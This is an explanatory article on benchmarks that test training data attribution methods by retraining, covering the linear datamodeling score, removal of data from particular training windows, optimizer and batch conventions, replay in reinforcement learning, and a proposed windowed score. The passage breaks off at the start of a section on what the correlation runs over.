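# Benchmarks that test, by retraining, which period of training shaped a model's behaviour

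## What data attribution predicts and how retraining checks it

Training data attribution estimates how pieces of training data changed a machine learning model's behaviour. For example, a developer may want to know which documents led a language model to repeat a false claim. Attribution methods usually score each training example by its importance, and some newer methods also estimate when in training an example had its effect. Both kinds of result imply a prediction about how the model would have behaved if the data had been missing, and the direct way to check it is to retrain the model without the data and see what changes. Researchers have an accepted way of doing this for importance scores, but for claims about timing they have several recent experiments and no standard benchmark.

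### Training in steps

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The loss is a number that says how badly the network does on an example; for a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each training step the program takes a handful of examples, the batch, and computes for each one a gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, step $k$ is

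$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameters before the step, $z_{ki}$ is the $i$-th of the $B$ examples in the batch, and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so an example keeps affecting the updates for some time after its own step.

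An epoch is one pass through all the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training or at the end. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it usually determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on the same data with different seeds give different models.

The equation suggests that timing could matter, because an example's gradient depends on $\theta_k$, the state of the model when the example arrives, and every later step acts on the change the example made.

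### Attribution as a prediction

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as a pipeline in which one chooses the training data, runs the learning algorithm, and measures something on the finished model. An attribution method, or estimator, predicts what that measurement would be for a changed training set without retraining the model. The test input is the query, and the number measured on it, such as the loss, is the readout. The retraining ground truth is the change in the readout when someone actually retrains the model on the changed set.

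The simplest changed training set lacks a single example. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write this leave-one-out effect as

$$\tau_{\text{LOO}} = f(z_q,\theta^{\star}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{z_m\})) - f(z_q,\theta^{\star})$$

that is, the readout $f$ on query $z_q$ after training without example $z_m$, minus the readout after training on everything. The definition is clean, but a poor basis for a test. A dataset of 50,000 examples needs 50,000 retraining runs, and the effect of one example is often smaller than the difference between two seeds. Evaluators therefore remove many examples at once.

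That idea comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which treats the result of training as something that can itself be learned from data. The researchers trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a different random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For each query, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's output from a list of zeros and ones marking which photographs were in the half. On new random halves, the correlation between the predictions and the true average outputs was above 0.99. A sum of one weight per included example could therefore predict a deep network's output without training the network, at least on average over seeds and for subsets of that kind. Fitting the formulas required a huge amount of computing, even at 17 seconds per model.

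### The linear datamodeling score

A year later, in *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turned the same idea into a test for estimators that need less compute. They were dissatisfied with the existing ways of judging attributions, because deciding whether the top-ranked examples look plausible is subjective, and success at a side task such as finding mislabelled data may depend on the quirks of that task.

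One of their own experiments shows that a text can plausibly support a model's answer without having caused it. They fine-tuned a language model on short texts that state facts, then removed some of the texts and trained again. Removing the texts that their estimator ranked highest cut accuracy on the related questions by 34%. Removing the texts that state the facts in question cut it by less than half as much, a difference that only retraining could have shown.

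Their test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The evaluator draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, all of the same size. Each subset corresponds to a mask, a record of which examples stay in and which are out. For a query $q$, the estimator has given every training example $i$ a score $\tau_q(i)$, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples kept:

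$$g_q(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_q(i)$$

The evaluator then trains a model on each subset and records the readout $F_q(S_j)$, usually as an average over a few seeds to reduce noise. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between predictions and readouts, computed for each query and averaged over all $Q$ queries:

$$\text{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\Big(\{g_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \{F_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

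Spearman correlation compares orderings. It replaces every number by its rank, and when there are no ties it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$. A value of 1 means the estimator put the subsets in exactly the right order, 0 is what guessing gives on average, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

In an invented case, there are six training examples and one query, whose loss is the readout. The estimator's scores are A −0.5, B −0.3, C −0.1, D 0, E +0.2 and F +0.4, so training on A should lower the loss most and training on F should raise it most. The evaluator draws five subsets of three examples and trains a model on each.

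| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.9 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| A, D, E | −0.3 | 2 | 1.42 | 3 |
| B, C, F | 0.0 | 3 | 1.35 | 2 |
| C, D, E | +0.1 | 4 | 1.71 | 5 |
| D, E, F | +0.6 | 5 | 1.66 | 4 |

Four subsets are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. If $\rho$ were 0.4 for a second query, the LDS would be the average of the two, 0.6. A test with five subsets is coarse because $\rho$ can change only in steps of 0.1. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training set, five models for each half, and 2,000 queries. This required 500 training runs, but the same 500 models can be used for every query and any number of estimators.

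The LDS ignores scale, so multiplying all the predictions in the table by ten would leave the 0.8 unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of older estimators before they could plot them against true losses, and the LDS would not have shown that this was necessary. The LDS also tests only predictions made by summing the scores of individual documents, which cannot capture interactions between them. If two documents carry the same fact, removing either one may do nothing while removing both has a large effect, and no fixed pair of scores can represent that. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on factual associations and found that a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in outcomes on unseen subsets, compared with 67% for a datamodel that allows for interactions. A low LDS can therefore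 come from bad scores or from data whose effects do not add up.

The LDS is still the usual test despite this. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) call it a standard metric in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* and devote the paper to reducing the computation it needs. *FrED* (2026), which uses knowledge graphs to help estimate the influence of external data, uses the 2023 formula unchanged. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) included the score as a validation command in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, and used it to compare four estimators on GPT-2, a small language model, with 400 retrained models and 50 queries. MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of training, scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates that calculation by dividing the run into a few segments, scored 0.387. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which work from a single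 checkpoint, scored 0.257 and 0.184.

An LDS value depends on the evaluation protocol as well as the attribution method, so two values are comparable only when the masks, the seeds and the training recipe match. Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, and got an LDS of 0.464. They averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten models and compared them with averages over five seeds for models trained on random halves of the data.

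### Why removal from the whole run cannot test timing

The LDS tests predictions about leaving examples out of the whole training run, so the GPT-2 comparison can't show whether estimators that follow training through time also get the timing right. The LDS mask has one entry per example, in or out. In a run of several epochs, leaving an example out removes every use of it together.

Suppose an estimator gives each example one score for the first half of training and another for the second. To predict a run that omits the example throughout, the evaluator adds the two scores, so only the total enters the LDS. Example A in the table had a total of −0.5. Three estimators could split that total as −0.5 early and 0 late, 0 early and −0.5 late, or −0.9 early and +0.4 late. All three would make the same predictions and get an LDS of 0.8, though at most one of them could be right about when A mattered.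 An example with −0.6 early and +0.6 late would be indistinguishable from D, which had no effect at any time. Such cancellation is a practical concern because, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) observed influence that changes sign during training.

Training for a single epoch, as developers often do with large language models, does not avoid the problem. Each example is used only once, so leaving it out removes it from only one step, and if the data order stays fixed, the masks contain some information about position. But each random mask removes examples from all over the run, and the LDS combines the results into a single correlation. An estimator that is accurate for late examples and useless for early ones can therefore get the same LDS as one that is mediocre throughout. If the evaluator averages over seeds that reshuffle the data,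 the effect of position also averages out.

Some estimators have no timing to test. The best-known family, influence functions, scores a training example $z$ for a query $z_q$ by

$$\nabla\ell(\theta,z_q)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

up to a sign and a constant. Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Everything in the formula comes from $\theta$, the parameters at the end of training. If the same document occurs twice in the data, once near the start and once near the finish, both copies have the same gradient at $\theta$ and so receive the same score, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, point out. The theory behind the formula assumes that the order of the data makes no difference to the finished model. That holds when the loss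 has a single minimum and training runs until it gets there, and large neural networks meet neither condition.

Bae and colleagues describe the same gap when a model trains on one dataset and then on another. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, and they treat the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, even if the model has partly forgotten the first.

The LDS does not penalize a time-blind score, meaning one that stays the same no matter when the example was used. The clearest case is the datamodel. Its only input is a list of which examples were present, which doesn't include when or in what order they were used. Yet Park and colleagues treat it as a nearly ideal way to do well on the LDS, except that it requires too much computation to be practical. A method can therefore get a high LDS without any information about timing.

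A low LDS over a whole run does not rule out accurate predictions over a short stretch of it. In experiments with small language models learning arithmetic, *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) found that a method's scores for a full run predicted the effects of removing data little better than chance, but the same method ranked removals well within most short windows. For the short windows, the paper changed the masks to remove data only from the steps under study. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on the smallest possible removal. Its measure, trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), is the change in final loss when one example is dropped from one step of one particular run.

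A test of timing removes data only within a training window, which is a continuous range of optimizer steps. The estimator must predict how much the readout would have changed if the data had been missing from that window but present during the rest of training, and how much that change would differ if the same data were removed from an earlier or later window.

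## Deciding what is removed, from when, and what is held fixed

To remove data from a window, a mask needs one entry for every use of an example, instead of one per example as in the LDS. Let $m_{ki}$ be 1 if the $i$-th example in the batch at step $k$ contributes to the update, and 0 if it does not. Stochastic gradient descent with mask $m$ is then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} m_{ki}\,\nabla L(z_{ki},\theta_k)$$

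A mask with every entry at 1 gives the original run. The retraining ground truth for a mask is $\Delta(m) = f(m) - f(\mathbf{1})$, the readout after training with the mask minus the readout of the original run. The mask does not specify what happens to the rest of the batch, the optimizer and the later data, so two evaluators who handle these differently will get different ground truths for the same removal.

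### Four ways to change a run

An invented model with a single parameter shows how much these choices matter. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0 and is both the model's prediction and the readout. Each training example is a target number $a$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, so training pulls the prediction towards the target. Training takes four steps at a learning rate of 0.5, with two examples per step: A = 8 and B = 4, then C = 4 and D = 0, then E = 5 and F = 2, then G = 6 and H = 4.

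| Change to the run | Prediction after step 2 | Final prediction | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Drop A from step 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Drop A, give B its share of the weight | 2 | 3.875 | −0.125 |
| Replace A with a new example, target 6 | 2.25 | 3.9375 | −0.0625 |
| Drop A and C from steps 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 3.5625 | −0.4375 |
| Skip steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 3.375 | −0.625 |
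| Swap A and G | 2.25 | 4.4375 | +0.4375 |

The smallest change sets a single entry of the mask to zero. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful training examples without assuming that training had reached a minimum. Their "counterfactual SGD" starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves one example's gradient out of every step that used it. A run of five epochs therefore has five entries set to zero rather than one. Computing the effect exactly takes one extra run per example, which was practical for their training sets of 200.

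Wang and colleagues narrowed the removal to one step and called the result trajectory-specific leave-one-out:

$$\text{TSLOO}^{(k)}(z;z_q) = \ell(\theta'_{\text{final}},z_q) - \ell(\theta_{\text{final}},z_q)$$

Here $\theta'_{\text{final}}$ denotes the final parameters when step $k$ runs without $z$ and every other step uses its original batch. A positive value means dropping the example raised the loss on the query, so the example had helped. When training lasts a single epoch, this removal is the same as Hara and colleagues'. In the invented model, dropping A from step 1 leaves the prediction at 1 instead of 3 after that step. Each later step halves the gap, and the final effect is −0.25.

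A larger intervention drops a subset $R$ of the examples throughout a window $W$, so that $m_{ki}=0$ whenever $z_{ki}$ is in $R$ and $k$ is in $W$. Dropping both A and C from the first two steps changes the final prediction by −0.4375. Dropping only A changes it by −0.25 and dropping only C by −0.0625, for a total of −0.3125. The joint effect is larger because C moves the prediction more when A is missing, since the prediction is then further from C's target. Adding up single-step effects would therefore give the wrong answer for the pair, even if each effect were correct.

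Lee and colleagues used window removal in *MathaMAGICal*. From each of four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, they trained for another 100 steps, making two passes over 25,600 blocks of text that the model had not yet seen. They then repeated this 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks, and measured the loss on eight queries at the end of the window. These continuations differed from the original run, using batches of 512 instead of 64 and, after five warmup steps, a constant learning rate instead of a steadily declining one. The test therefore measures what the blocks did in a branch off the original run. This is a sound way to test an estimator, but it does not establish what any block did in the run that produced the finished model.

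An evaluator can also skip every update in a window. In Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, the window is a stage of development such as pretraining or fine-tuning, and the question is how the model would have behaved if the stage's updates had not occurred. For a step in the skipped stage, the state is simply copied forward:

$$(\theta_{k+1},v_{k+1}) = (\theta_k,v_k)\quad\text{for } k\in W$$

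The velocity $v$ is the running total of past gradients that an optimizer with momentum keeps. Skipping a period of training tests a claim about that period rather than about particular data, so it cannot be used to check how an estimator divides the effect among the documents.

Finally, an evaluator can move data to another time. This could matter because, as Wang and colleagues describe, an early document about quantum computing keeps more of its effect on the final model if it stays one of the few on its subject than if many similar documents follow and teach the model much the same thing. Their definition covers only removal, so the swap in the table is an illustration, not a published protocol. Exchanging A and G keeps the data and the batch sizes the same but raises the final prediction by 0.4375. A time-blind score predicts no change from a swap, which makes swaps an attractive test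 of timing. However, a swap moves two examples, so the result reflects the combined effect of both moves.

### The rest of the batch

Removing an example leaves its batch one example short. Hara and colleagues still divide by the original batch size. Wang and colleagues write the update as a sum, with no division, and Ilyas and Engstrom multiply each example's loss by a weight and set the removed example's weight to zero. All three conventions leave the other examples' contributions to that step unchanged.

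Many training programs would instead average over the remaining examples, which gives each of them more weight. In the table, this halves the effect of dropping A, from −0.25 to −0.125, because B's weight doubles. Refilling the batch with a new example halves the effect again, but only because the replacement has a target of 6; with a target of 8, the effect would have been zero. Refilling therefore measures the difference between an example and its replacement.

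Keeping the original divisor suits someone who wants to know what an example contributed. A data curator with a fixed budget of training tokens would replace the removed data, so refilling is closer to the decision the curator faces. The choice matters most when the removals are large. If half of every batch is removed and the divisor stays the same, the gradients are roughly half as large, and the ground truth mixes the effect of removing the content with the effect of taking smaller steps. Adam divides by a running measure of gradient size, so it would undo much of this shrinkage over a long window but not over a few steps.

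Refilling can also change the mix of training data, as happened in another of Lee and colleagues' experiments. They deleted 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, trained on the remainder for eight epochs, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. When the deleted blocks were web text, arithmetic rose from 50% to 57.1% of the training data. The model then solved 15 more of the 200 test problems than the random control, but they do not attribute the gain to the absence of web text, because the model had also seen proportionally more arithmetic.

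### The schedule and the optimizer

Most training runs change the learning rate over time. Suppose the rates for four steps are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an evaluator skips step 2. If the schedule advances over the gap, the last two steps use 0.2 and 0.1. If it pauses, they use 0.3 and 0.2, and the later data have a larger effect than in the original run. Zhang and colleagues let the schedule advance, so each later step keeps its original batch and learning rate. This isolates the skipped updates, but it represents a slightly odd case in which the developer omits a stage yet continues the schedule as if it had run. The two conventions are equivalent when each stage has its own schedule and the skipped window covers a whole stage.

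Momentum raises a similar question. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the velocity from just before the gap carries over into the first update of the next stage. Resetting it to zero would discard the lingering effect of examples from before the window, which the test isn't meant to remove. But if the developer's pipeline always started a stage with a fresh optimizer, the velocity would have been reset anyway. The most defensible rule is to follow the pipeline and treat the original and changed runs alike.

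Skipping a step also differs from removing all its data. If the gradients are zero but the optimizer still runs, the parameters keep moving because of their existing velocity. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and a constant learning rate, they would eventually travel a further nine times the distance that the current velocity moves them in one step. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, would also continue. The two interventions have the same effect in the invented model only because it uses neither momentum nor weight decay.

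Adam applies only about a tenth of an example's gradient at that example's own step, and the rest over later steps, when the decay rate for its average of past gradients is at the common setting of 0.9. Deng and colleagues point out that removing an example also changes the average of squared gradients, which sets the step size of every parameter. A faithful retraining run has to start from a checkpoint that includes both averages and update them without the example.

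### Later data and the time of the readout

All the definitions so far keep the later batches as they were. Deleting a document from the dataset and restarting the program with the same seed does not guarantee this, because the program now shuffles a shorter list and may order the remaining documents differently. Replaying a recorded log is safer. According to Deng and colleagues, a log is enough to match the batches, the curriculum (the planned order of the data) and the learning-rate schedule.

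Restarting a run partway through requires more than the stored parameters. When Lee and colleagues resumed their main run after it hit a time limit at step 88,788, they also restored the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. A restarted run can still differ slightly from the original because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Deng and colleagues judged this error small compared with the errors of the estimators they studied. An evaluator can measure it by replaying the run with nothing removed. Any effect smaller than the difference between the replay and the original is not usable as ground truth.

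The evaluator must also decide when to take the readout. Dropping A and C lowers the prediction by 1.75 at the end of the window, but later examples shrink this difference to 0.4375 by the end of training. The effect can also change sign. After step 2 the swap has lowered the prediction, but once A arrives in step 4 the prediction is higher than in the original run. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *RL-IF*, where they removed individual samples from the training of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Two of the samples appeared harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial over a longer one.

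Someone investigating a released model needs the readout at the end of training, because that is the model people use. A readout at the end of the window is better for studying what the model learned in that period, before later data obscured it. It also takes less compute, since the evaluator can stop there. But it can miss a delayed result. In Lee and colleagues' short windows, the removals measurably changed the loss, but accuracy moved by no more than a few problems out of 200 during a window, and the jump in accuracy came later. Those tests support claims about which blocks lowered the loss at the time, but they give little direct evidence about which blocks produced the eventual skill.

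### This run or the average run

The effect of a removal can depend on the seed. Let $s$ stand for everything random about a run, and let $\Delta_s(m)$ be the effect of mask $m$ in run $s$. The fixed-run target is $\Delta_s(m)$ for the run that actually took place, and the average-run target is $\mathbb{E}_s[\Delta_s(m)]$, the mean over possible runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom introduced the fixed-run version under the name "single-model" attribution. They start from the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(m)$, which has two parts when training is random:

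$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat f(m)-f_s(m))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(m)-\mathbb{E}_s[f_s(m)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}_s[f_s(m)]$$

A better estimator can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no prediction based only on the choice of data can remove. If the evaluator fixes the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, the second part is zero and a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

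Predicting the result of a fixed run is harder than predicting the average over seeds. Averaging correct predictions for each run gives the correct average, but a correct prediction of the average can still be wrong for individual runs. For example, if removing a document raises the loss by 0.3 in one run and lowers it by 0.1 in another, a prediction of +0.1 is right on average but has the wrong sign for the second run.

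The difference appears to be large for small pieces of data. Lee and colleagues ranked the same text blocks by influence in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, and the rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. But the types of text that contained the most influential blocks stayed much the same. The rankings used attribution scores rather than effects measured by retraining, so some of the disagreement may be error in the scores. Error probably does not explain all of it, because the same method predicted retraining well in most of its short windows. If the pattern is general, a benchmark for individual documents should use the fixed run. One based on the average run should remove whole categories of data, because removing individual documents may have very little average effect to predict.

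When the question is about timing, reshuffling the data for every seed is a problem for the average-run target because it averages out the effect of position. An evaluator can instead keep the data order fixed and vary only the initial parameters, or shuffle within each stage but never between stages. Both options average over a narrower set of runs than the usual LDS does.

An auditor would normally want the fixed run. Zhang and colleagues give the example of finding out whether a model's racial bias emerged in pretraining or in fine-tuning. The model already exists and may have done harm, so the auditor needs to know its own history. Tracing that history requires the developer's logs and checkpoints, and without them an auditor can at best estimate an average over similar runs. The average is the right target if the complaint is about the training recipe, for instance that it tends to produce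 biased models whatever the seed.

A data curator is usually planning a future run whose random seed has not been chosen, and so needs to know the average effect across seeds. Curators also have a practical reason to care about timing, because selecting good data during training takes computation. In a run with a 410-million-parameter language model, Wang and colleagues got about the same improvement from selecting only in the early and late parts of training as from selecting throughout. To predict whether the same schedule would help in another run, a curator needs its average effect.

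### When the model helps to produce its own data

Replaying the original data assumes that the data would have been the same without the removed example. This is reasonable for language model pretraining, because the documents exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a record of its own actions and rewards. Removing one experience changes the learner, which may then act differently and collect different data.

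A hypothetical learner has two buttons, each with a score that starts at 0. Each round, it presses the button with the higher score, or the right one if they tie, and adds the reward to that button's score. The right button usually gives a reward of 1, but in round 1 it gives −1. The learner therefore presses the left button in round 2 and gets −5. After round 2, the right button's score is −1 and the left button's is −5, so the right button leads by 4.

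If the evaluator removes the update from round 1 and replays the recorded second round, the scores are 0 and −5, and the lead grows to 5. If the learner may instead choose again, the scores are still tied when round 2 begins, so it presses the right button, receives the usual 1, and ends with a lead of only 1. The unlucky first round strengthened the learner's preference for the better button, by leading it to find out how bad the other button was, but replay makes that round appear to have weakened the preference.

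Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives the general version. Let $D$ be the recorded later data, and let $\theta(D)$ and $\theta'(D)$ be the final learners with and without the update under study. Replay and renewed collection then measure

$$\Delta^{\text{rep}} = f(\theta'(D)) - f(\theta(D))$$

$$\Delta^{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_{D'\sim P'}\big[f(\theta'(D'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D\sim P}\big[f(\theta(D))\big]$$

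where $P$ and $P'$ are the distributions of the data that the original and the changed learner would go on to collect. Everything up to and including the experience in question stays as it happened. For a small change in the weight of the experience, the effect with renewed collection equals the average replay effect plus a correction. The correction adds up how much more or less likely each possible future becomes, multiplied by how well the learner does in that future. If later data do not depend on the learner, the correction is zero.

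Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs in a learning problem with two actions and two rounds. A further theorem shows that knowing the original probability of every possible future, and how the changed learner would end up after each one, is not always enough to work out the effect with renewed collection, because this information does not include how the probabilities shift when the learner changes. A benchmark therefore generally needs the environment or a simulator of it, not only a log. If the learner affects the future only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those choices are known, the evaluator can instead reweight the recorded futures, as long as the original learner had some chance of producing every future that the changed learner could.

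Replay may still be a good approximation. Under Rege's assumptions, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the rate is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of any action. Rege also defines a compromise in which the data respond to the change for $L$ rounds, and then the evaluator returns to the original rule for generating data. Setting $L=0$ gives average replay, and setting $L$ to the number of remaining rounds gives full renewed collection.

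Liu and colleagues built a retraining test for RL-LOO, the change in a downstream measure after removing one use of one sample from a batch. This includes the effect of any change in the data that the learner collects afterwards. Single samples had too little effect to stand out from the randomness of the environment, so the main test removed groups. It covered two consecutive rounds of training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each robot, they drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples, retrained 32 times without each subset, and let the updated learner collect new data each time. They averaged the change in validation loss over the 32 runs and repeated the whole test with three seeds, which took 3,200 short retraining runs per seed for each robot.

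It is not entirely clear what a sample is here. Training for both robots collects 4,096 records per round and goes over them 20 times, so a sample in these subsets is presumably one use of a record rather than a distinct record.

The estimator that accounts for changes in later data had an LDS of 0.192 on Ant and 0.218 on HalfCheetah. A version that ignores those changes scored 0.191 and 0.218. TracIn, an older method that multiplies gradients without following the later training, scored 0.055 and 0.138. Following the later updates clearly helped, but accounting for changes in the data made no visible difference. The test had only two rounds, so the learner had just one chance to collect different data and there was little for the correction to account for.

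The correction may matter more on FrozenLake, a small grid navigation task. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs there to test removals of single samples, again over two rounds. The full estimator had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, against 0.46 without the correction and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking is uncertain. But the learning rate was 50 times higher than on the robots, and Rege's result suggests that the correction should be larger at a higher rate. Liu and colleagues also report a comparison that holds the later data fixed. It has a different target, so good agreement there is not evidence that an estimator can predict what happens when the learner collects new data.

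### What a benchmark must declare

Rege argues that an attribution question is incomplete until it specifies the unit to remove, what happens to later data, and the quantity to evaluate. A retraining test of timing needs somewhat more detail:

- the unit (one use of an example, all its uses in a window, or whole updates) and the exact steps affected
- whether the rest of the batch keeps its weight, gains weight or receives a replacement, and where replacements come from
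- the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer state at both edges of the window
- whether later data are replayed, reshuffled or newly collected, and for how many rounds
- the readout, the step at which the evaluator takes it, and its sign, since Lee and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from Wang and colleagues
- whether the target is one run or an average, and what varies between the runs in the average
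- how far the readout moves when the evaluator replays the run with nothing removed

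## Scoring predictions by training window

After retraining the model without some of the data in some windows, the evaluator compares the measured changes with the estimator's predictions. The LDS does this for data removed from the whole run, and extending it to individual windows requires only one more index.

### One score for each example and window

Divide the run into windows $w=1,\dots,W$. A cell $(i,w)$ stands for every use of example $i$ in window $w$. A mask has one entry per cell, with $m_{iw}=1$ if the cell stays in and $m_{iw}=0$ if the evaluator removes it. The estimator gives each cell a score $\tau_q(i,w)$, and its prediction for a mask is the sum of the scores of the cells kept:

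$$g_q(m)=\sum_{w=1}^{W}\sum_{i} m_{iw}\,\tau_q(i,w)$$

The evaluator retrains with $M$ different masks and records the readout $F_q$ for each. The windowed LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and readouts, averaged over the queries:

$$\text{windowed LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho\Big(\{g_q(m^{(j)})\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \{F_q(m^{(j)})\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

For the average-run target, $F_q$ is the expected readout over training randomness, as in the ordinary LDS that Vary and colleagues use. For the fixed-run target, it is the readout of one replay with the mask applied. An evaluator can sum the predicted effects of the removed cells instead of the scores of the kept cells. The two sums differ only by a constant, so they rank the masks identically. The examples below use removal effects because they are easier to read.

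This general form is meant for explanation and is not a published benchmark. It reduces to the ordinary LDS if one window covers the whole run, or if every mask removes each example from all windows or from none. If each window is a single step and each mask removes a single cell, the retrained effects are TSLOO values. The index $i$ can also stand for a group of examples, such as all the web text. To compare windows in a one-epoch run, the evaluator has to use groups, because each example occurs in only one window.

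Several existing estimators could fill in such a grid. Wang and colleagues estimate an effect for each example at each step, so adding up the steps in a window gives a score for the cell. Zhang and colleagues add up the estimated effects of steps in the same way to score a whole stage. SOURCE, the estimator from Bae and colleagues, works with stretches of training directly. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE estimates the effect of removing an example from the first dataset as proportional to

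$$\nabla f(z_q,\theta)^{\top}\,\bar{\mathbf{S}}_2\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_1$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{r}}_1$ is the shift in the parameters that the removal causes by the end of the first stage, and $\bar{\mathbf{S}}_2$ shrinks the parts of that shift that the second stage overwrites.

### A score without timing can pass the ordinary test

In an invented example, a run has three windows and two groups of documents. Removing group A from window 1 raises the final loss by 6, removing it from window 2 changes nothing, and removing it from window 3 lowers the loss by 2. For group B the three effects are 1, 1 and 0. The effects add up exactly, so removing A from the whole run raises the loss by 4 and removing B raises it by 2.

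A time-blind estimator predicts both totals correctly but spreads them evenly across the windows, assigning 1.33 to A and 0.67 to B in each. The ordinary LDS uses only whole-group removals (nothing, B, A or both). The predictions match the true effects of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the correlation is 1.

The result is very different when the evaluator removes one cell at a time:

| Removal | True effect | True rank | Time-blind prediction | Predicted rank |
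|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from window 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.33 | 5 |
| A from window 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 5 |
| A from window 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.33 | 5 |
| B from window 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B from window 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B from window 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 2 |

Rank 1 is the lowest value, and tied values share the average of their ranks. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks, which here is about −0.20. The Pearson correlation between the effects themselves is +0.14. Six removals are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, so the minus sign means little. On this test, the time-blind score predicts about as well as guessing.

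Within each window, the time-blind score ranks A above B, which is right only in window 1. It can't rank the windows for a given group, because it predicts the same effect in all of them. The correlation for a single group is therefore undefined, since the calculation divides by the spread of the predicted ranks, which is zero. Heidari and colleagues record such cases as undefined rather than zero, which is reasonable for comparing datamodels. In a benchmark for timing, leaving undefined values out of the average would remove the part of the test that time-blind scores are bound to fail, so it makes more sense to count them as zero.

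A time-blind score can also get a high windowed LDS. If most of the data have about the same effect in every window, spreading each example's total evenly over the windows is nearly correct. A positive windowed LDS is therefore weak evidence of accurate timing. To measure how much the timing contributed, an evaluator can replace each example's scores with their average over the windows and recompute the correlation on the same masks, which requires no further retraining.

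The masks can also be chosen so that a method cannot succeed if it ignores timing. In this design, every mask removes the same groups, each from exactly one window, and only the choice of window varies. The example has nine such masks. A time-blind method predicts an effect of 2 for all of them, while the true effects range from −2, when both groups are missing from window 3, to 7, when both are missing from window 1. Each group must appear about equally often in every window, or a method that only counts how often groups are used would get some credit. Like the swap in the previous section, this design is an illustration, not a published protocol.

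### What the correlation runs over

Published tests have calculated correlations across one variable at a time, such as the data, the windows or the test points, while holding the others fixed. The choice of variable determines which errors a test can detect.

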